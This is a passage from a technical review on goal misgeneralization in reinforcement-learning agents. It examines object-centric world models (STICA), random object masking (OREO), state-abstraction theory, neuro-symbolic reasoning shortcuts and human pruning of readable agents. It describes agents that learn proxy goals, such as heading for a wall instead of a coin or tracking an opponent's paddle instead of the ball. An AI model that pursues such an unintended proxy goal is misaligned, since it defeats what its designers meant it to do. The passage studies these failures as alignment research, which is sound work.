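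An agent can also learn a successful policy from discovered objects. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that learns slots, a world model and a policy together. STICA stores the unchanging background in a separate vector, which helps keep the background out of the slots.

STICA's main addition is a score pₖ between 0 and 1 for each slot, which estimates how relevant the object is to the agent's decision. Let aₖ be the attention that the policy would normally give to slot k when choosing an action, and a₀ the attention it gives to the token that collects the result. STICA changes the weight of slot k to

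aₖpₖ / (a₀ + Σₗ aₗpₗ).

Suppose two objects with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 each receive 0.4 of the attention, and the token keeps the remaining 0.2. The objects' weights then become 0.60 and 0.07. The paper calls this "causality-aware" but explains that the term refers to dependence between tokens, not causal inference.

The researchers tested STICA on eight navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated 3D environments. The agent sees the scene from its own viewpoint and must avoid obstacles while reaching a green area or pressing a green button among yellow ones. Averaged over the tasks and three runs, STICA scored 12.38 and DreamerV3 scored 10.20. On the simplest task, however, DreamerV3 scored higher, with 19.13 against STICA's 13.63.

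Tests with parts of STICA removed suggest that discovering objects was not enough on its own. In two of the button tasks, an object-based world model with an ordinary policy did only marginally better than a similar model without objects. Adding attention to the policy helped noticeably, and adding the relevance scores gave a substantial further improvement.

The contrast with Ferraro and colleagues' results may be due to the tasks, since touching a button requires less precision than gripping a cube. In Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, STICA pushed a block to a fixed place in only 33% of episodes, although this was about twice DreamerV3's rate. The best slot agent in the original benchmark managed the same task 79% of the time after 20 times as many training steps, so slots can work for tasks that involve contact.

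Nishimoto and Matsubara also mapped STICA's attention. The network that estimates future reward attended only to the green target, while the policy also gave some attention to other objects, which it has to avoid. These maps are better evidence of the agent's goal than a score would be. But the researchers didn't test the agent after a distribution shift, so we can't tell whether it would keep its goal or its skill. The target also kept moving during training, so the reward already distinguished reaching the target from reaching any fixed place.

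In CoinRun, the relevance scores would be learned from the same reward as the policy, so training could give a high score to the coin, the wall or both. The designers might at least be able to see from a map of the agent's attention that the agent had focused on the wall.

### Hiding objects at random

Researchers can also hide discovered objects during training so that the agent can't depend on any single one. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) presents OREO, which does this for agents that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions.

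An imitator can predict an expert's next action from a cue that the expert never used. In Pong, an imitator trained on normal images relied on the score display and played poorly, whether or not the display was visible during testing. An imitator trained with the display hidden learned to play from the rest of the image, and could still play when the display was shown again.

OREO doesn't require anyone to know which cue is misleading. It works as follows:

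1. A network turns each image into a grid of vectors and replaces every vector with the nearest of 512 learned codes. A second network rebuilds the image from these codes. Similar things, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.
2. For each training image, OREO hides every code with a probability of one half. All grid positions that share a hidden code disappear together.
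3. The imitator learns to predict the expert's action from what remains. OREO doubles the remaining values so that the input keeps the same average strength.

If f(s) is the grid of features for image s, M the random mask and a the expert's action, the imitator minimises

L = −log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M),

where ⊙ multiplies each position by its mask value, 0 or 1. When the imitator plays the game, nothing is hidden.

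The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen as a number. In the recordings, this number helps predict what the expert does next. Once the imitator plays by itself, the number shows its own last action, and copying it may repeat a mistake. OREO's human-normalized score averaged 105.6% over eight runs, against 73.2% for plain imitation. Hiding random blocks of the grid, without regard to objects, reached 91.7%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on objects. The median scores were much closer, at 51.2% for OREO and 44.1% for plain imitation, so large gains in some games raised the average.

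OREO also helped in a driving simulator, where it raised the success rate on full navigation routes from 16.9% to 35.7%. All these tests measure skill rather than which goal an agent pursues, because copying the last action is a shortcut for choosing the next move.

Imitation and reward learning allow different shortcuts. An imitator learns from the expert's action at every step, so copying the previous action can fit the recordings well even if it leads to poor play. A reward-trained agent that did this would earn less reward, so training would discourage the habit. But running to the end of a CoinRun level earns the full reward in training. To reduce goal misgeneralization, random hiding would have to make the agent prefer the coin to the end of the level, even though training rewards both equally.

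The earlier example of a coin and a wall on a line suggests that it wouldn't. Suppose training hides each of the two distances half the time, independently, and doubles it when visible. For a level in which both distances equal d, the average squared error is

d² [(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²].

The first term in the brackets is the error without hiding, and the other two are the extra error that hiding causes. The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/3. In the test level, where the coin is 2 steps to the left and the wall 6 steps to the right, the sum is −2/3 + 6/3 = +4/3, so the agent moves right, away from the coin.

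Hiding objects does remove the effect of scale. If the designer doubles the wall's distance in the input, its weight halves and its contribution stays the same, so making the wall more salient no longer reduces the coin's influence. But doubling the coin's distance, which helped in the original example, no longer helps either. A neural network could learn a more complicated rule for levels in which both objects are visible, and the training reward still wouldn't determine which object that rule favours. Hiding objects would not affect the policy "keep moving right", which works equally well when every object is hidden.

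## Whether structure only moves the problem to the choice of abstraction

In the coin-and-wall examples, object structure turned the agent back towards the coin only after someone had removed the wall from the input, enlarged the coin's distance or measured positions from the coin. An abstraction is this kind of choice about which objects, attributes and relations the agent can see. A sceptic can therefore object that the person who chose the abstraction separated the two goals, not the prior.

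The objection comes in three versions. The most sweeping is that structure brings no gain. A more moderate version is that the gain is real but comes from what the designer already knew about the goal. The mildest is that the problem moves, but to a smaller place that people can inspect. Developers of readable agents argue something close to this themselves.

### Gains in skill without knowledge of the goal

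For skill, the Atari results contradict the sweeping claim that structure only moves the problem to the choice of abstraction. Agents were much more robust when given positions relative to the player instead of absolute positions, and choosing the player as the anchor required little knowledge of the goal. Derstroff and colleagues pick the object that the agent's actions most directly act on or through, which would be the same whether the player had to collect cauldrons or avoid them. But the experiments did not measure which of two goals an agent learned when both fit the training rewards equally well, so the claim remains untested for goals.

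The moderate version is harder to dismiss, because nearly every change that turned the agent towards the coin would have turned it towards the wall if the designer had applied it to the wall instead. The exception is a built-in mirror symmetry, which a designer could include only because left and right ought to be interchangeable. It rules out "always move right" without any information about the coin, but the agent can still head for the wall. The designer needs to know something about the goal to favour one visible object over another.

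### What an abstraction can discard at no cost

In reinforcement learning theory, a state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s), and the agent treats all states with the same φ(s) as identical. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) defined five types, which differ in what they preserve, in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. The table gives the results as Walsh, Li and Littman restate them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring.

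| What the abstraction preserves | Is the best abstract policy also best in the original task? | Does Q-learning find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may not settle |
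| Only the best action | Not always | Not always |

The failure in the last row is surprising, because the agent can still represent the best policy. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, explain it with a two-step task. In the first step, one action gives no reward and leads to a state where the agent can earn 3. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the agent can earn at most 1. The same action is best in both later states, so a designer might merge them. Both first actions then seem to lead to the same state, and the agent learns to take the immediate 1, for a total of 2 instead of 3. An abstraction can therefore prevent the agent from learning to pursue the intended goal, even when it still allows that goal to be expressed.

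All these guarantees apply to the task the designer built the abstraction for. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin's position can be inferred from the wall's. Dropping the coin's position therefore merges no two situations that occur in training, so it is allowed under even the strictest type of abstraction in the table. The agent loses no reward until the coin is moved, and then it has no way to find the coin. The wall's position could be dropped instead, since it can be inferred from the coin's.

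Jong and Stone describe the general pattern. If a designer duplicates a variable that the agent needs, each copy is irrelevant while the other remains, but the agent still needs one of them. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) notes that abstraction always discards information and may leave an agent unable to represent good policies. It combines abstractions with multi-step actions so that near-optimal policies remain available. This protects the agent from a poor abstraction of the task at hand, but gives no way to tell which of two duplicates will matter in a different task.

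A designer can look at more than one task. Walsh and colleagues' method solves a sample of source tasks, determines which features matter in each, and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. If the sample is large enough, the first four types in the table retain their guarantees in new tasks from the same distribution. Walsh and colleagues warn that the selected features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is rare.

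Suppose a feature matters in 2% of tasks. A sample of 50 tasks then has a 36% chance of including no task where it matters (0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 200 has about a 2% chance. If the feature matters in none of the available tasks, as with the coin's position in the standard CoinRun levels, a larger sample doesn't help. Under abstraction theory, as in ordinary training, the agent therefore needs some experience in which the two goals require different behavior.

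### How one rule allows 27 meanings

The discussion so far has assumed that an input called "coin" really describes the coin. This is true of lists read from a game's memory, because people decided what each entry means. It may be false if a network learns the concepts itself, a problem that research on neuro-symbolic systems has examined in detail. In these systems, a neural network turns an image into concepts and logical rules derive the answer from them, but training usually checks only the answer.

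*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses reasoning shortcuts, in which a system fits the training answers as well as possible with concepts that don't have their intended meanings. In the main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light always gives the right answer.

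They also show how to count such solutions. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the concepts that the network reports and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A mapping α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

With two yes-or-no concepts, there are four kinds of scene: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. The network must output "neither" for an empty road, since any other output would stop the car. For each of the other three scenes, it can output any of the three combinations that stop the car. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and only one of them is correct.

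More data of the same kind would not reduce this number, because the training set already contains all four kinds of scene. Restricting the network can reduce it. If the pedestrian concept may depend only on pedestrians and the red-light concept only on red lights, a property called disentanglement, only the correct mapping fits. But this works only if training includes pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians. The next table applies the counting rule to three training sets.

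| Scenes in training | Mappings that fit, unrestricted network | Mappings that fit, disentangled network |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 27 | 1 |
| No pedestrian without a red light | 36 | 2 |
| Pedestrian and red light only together | 48 | 3 |

The last row resembles CoinRun, where the coin and the wall always occur together. In the three remaining mappings, the network detects both pedestrians and red lights, only pedestrians, or only red lights. Object structure, which gives each thing its own entry, eliminates the other 45 of the 48 mappings but gives no basis for choosing among these three.

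Experiments with handwritten digits are consistent with these counts. The network sees two digits and learns only from their sum. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that the network could report an 8 and a 2 for every pair that adds up to 10, without learning to read digits. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on all possible pairs and kept only runs that fitted the sums almost perfectly. Depending on the system, between 82.9% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut, but none did when the networks were disentangled.

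They then trained disentangled networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the shortcuts returned. One system's F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99.3% for the sums and 0.2% for the digits.

### Which conditions remove the wrong meanings

A second task can help if it uses the same concepts differently. If the network must also answer a question that depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, 4 of the 27 mappings remain, and the three wrong ones misreport the red light only when a pedestrian is present. In the digit experiments, networks that learned to predict only the sum of certain pairs hardly ever identified the digits correctly. When they also had to predict the product, their digit scores rose above 98% in all three systems.

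Another remedy is to make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, so it must assign different concepts to different scenes. In the stop example, this reduces the 27 mappings to 6, because the network can still swap the concepts it assigns to the three stopping scenes. Slot attention also learns by reconstructing images. Reconstruction can keep a coin distinct from a wall, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should pursue.

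Having people label the concepts is the most dependable remedy but also the most expensive. On a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, labels raised one system's average concept score from 39.4% to 60.5%, but its score for choosing the right driving action fell from 71.4% to 68.2%.

Even perfect concepts are not enough for a reinforcement-learning agent, because it also has to learn the rule that turns concepts into actions. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe joint reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives the right answers in training even though its concepts, its rule, or both are wrong. Such shortcuts can vastly outnumber those that arise when the rule is fixed in advance. An agent that correctly recognises coins and walls can still learn the wrong rule, "go to the wall", so an accurate object list can fail to reduce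 goal misgeneralization.

Rules written by people also carry a risk, because a network can satisfy them in unintended ways. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. An agent told to go to any coin it sees could comply by never reporting a coin, at least if no reward depended on coins.

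Some ambiguities remain even with complete data. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), which studies agents whose tasks are temporal logic formulas, calls these "unremovable" shortcuts and gives an algorithm to find them. For example, if a task is to visit a key and a coin in either order, swapping the two names changes no reward. This does no harm until someone reuses the concepts. The car that classifies pedestrians as red lights drives safely under its original rule, but an ambulance that uses the same network and is allowed to cross red lights will drive on when there are people in the road.

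Checking a large set of concepts for shortcuts is itself hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider the case where every concept value must have a different meaning. The solution is unique only if no two values can be swapped. If the only training sums are 3 + 2 and 4 + 5, this condition fails, because swapping 3 and 2 changes neither sum. The researchers also show that meeting the condition does not guarantee a unique solution. Deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Small sets of concepts may still be easy to check.

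### What people can see and remove

Developers of readable agents can reasonably reply that when the problem is in a list of named relations, a person can find it and remove it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes SCoBots, whose users can remove attributes such as colour, whole functions such as distance, a function's use on one pair of objects, or actions that serve no purpose. In Pong, removing the vertical distance between the two paddles corrected an agent that had followed its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

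Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting pixel agents, did not reveal this problem. They highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, and they made the decisions of a pixel agent playing Pong look sensible. But the same kind of agent failed to catch the ball once the opponent was hidden. In this case, the readable relations revealed an unsuspected shortcut, which supports the mildest version of the objection.

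Users can also reward an agent for its relations to objects, by adding

R = Σₖ αₖgₖ

to the game's own reward, where gₖ is the value of relation k and αₖ is a weight that the user chooses. A negative weight on the distance between the paddle and the ball, for instance, encourages the agent to stay near the ball. With human guidance, which can include such rewards, SCoBots completed the level in *Kangaroo* in 100% of cases when the researchers tested them on the intended goal. That is a useful result, but it fits the moderate version of the objection, since a person had supplied information about the goal.

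Pruning requires someone to recognise the shortcut. This is easy in Pong, where the ball is obviously what matters. It would be harder in the maze where agents trained on a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. A reviewer might see that the agent relies on "distance to the nearest yellow object", but whether this is a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. The right concepts to prune also vary between games. Colour is useless in Pong, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

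The list also grows quickly. With n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 objects make 45 pairs. Four functions for every pair make 180 features, or 760 with 20 objects. Tied goals add to the work because a reviewer has to find features that carry the same information in training, and 180 features form 16,110 pairs. A program could find features that coincide in the training data much faster than a person could, but if it matched "distance to coin" with "distance to wall", someone would still have to choose between them.

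A reviewer can't find every proxy by reading the list of inputs. To catch "keep moving right", a reviewer would have to read the policy and notice that it never uses information about the coin, much as Marton did with the first DistShift tree. This is feasible for a small tree but much less so for a neural network that receives 180 features.

If the concepts are learned, their names can mislead. The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights would report a stop as a response to a red light that isn't there. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, such systems tend to assign high confidence even to badly learned concepts, and people tend to assume that a concept means what its name suggests.

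One technique in that overview reduces the work of inspection. It trains several concept networks that all fit the answers but pushes them to use different concepts. If the networks still agree on a concept, the training data probably determine its meaning, so people can concentrate their labelling on the concepts where the networks disagree and the meaning is still open. In the experiments, 5 to 10 networks were enough. A similar group of agents might reveal that one pursues the coin and another the wall, but this would require levels where the coin is away from the wall.

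### Letting a program choose the abstraction

If inspection takes too much work, a program could choose the abstraction. Jong and Stone tested automatic selection in 2005 on a taxi task with 500 states. They trained 25 agents separately for about 75,000 steps each and used a statistical test to find where the best action didn't depend on a given variable. The method correctly found that the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also use statistical tests to choose an abstraction, with a guarantee that holds for limited data.

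Such selectors judge relevance by the training task. In CoinRun, either the coin's position or the wall's would test as irrelevant as long as the other remained. A program that tested every variable separately and dropped every one that tested as irrelevant would lose both. A program that also tested the two together would keep one of them, but nothing in the training data would favor keeping the coin's.

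Jong and Stone guard against bad abstractions by letting their agent either use an abstraction or ignore it. The agent uses rewards to learn where the abstraction is unsafe. This would help a CoinRun agent that kept training after the coin moved, but not one that had to act correctly straight away.

More recent methods automate other parts of the choice of abstraction. STICA learns relevance scores, but these would not distinguish the coin from the wall if both predicted reward equally well in training. A reward machine divides a task into stages and gives rewards for moving between them, but a user normally has to write a function for each environment and task that reports events such as "key collected". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for this function by applying formulas directly to the agent's observations. However, if a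 program had to learn the formula for success from ordinary CoinRun levels, "the character is at the coin" and "the character is at the wall" would fit equally well. Derstroff and colleagues leave automatic choice of the anchor for relative coordinates to future work.

Unlike these selectors, a language model has information from outside the training levels. In Nait El Barj and Sautory's maze experiment, GPT-4 usually identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. A similar model could probably screen 180 named relations quickly and flag the suspicious ones.

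Something must determine the model's choice too. If the designers describe the goal in the prompt, as they did in the maze experiment, the model applies their knowledge of the goal, and the moderate version of the objection holds. This could still be worthwhile, since writing "collect the coin" is much easier than reviewing 180 relations. If the designers leave the goal out, the model has to rely on general expectations, for example that characters in platform games collect coins. That would probably work in CoinRun, but it might fail in keys and chests, where collecting every key sounds like a sensible goal. There is also little convention to guide a choice between a red line and a yellow gem.

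The model would also depend on the names in the list. Slots are unnamed vectors, so the model would first need another way to learn what each one represents. Researchers could measure this dependence by giving a model the same relations twice, once with names such as "coin" and "wall" and once with neutral labels such as "object A" and "object B". If it kept the coin only in the named version, its choice would have come from the names, not from the agent's experience.
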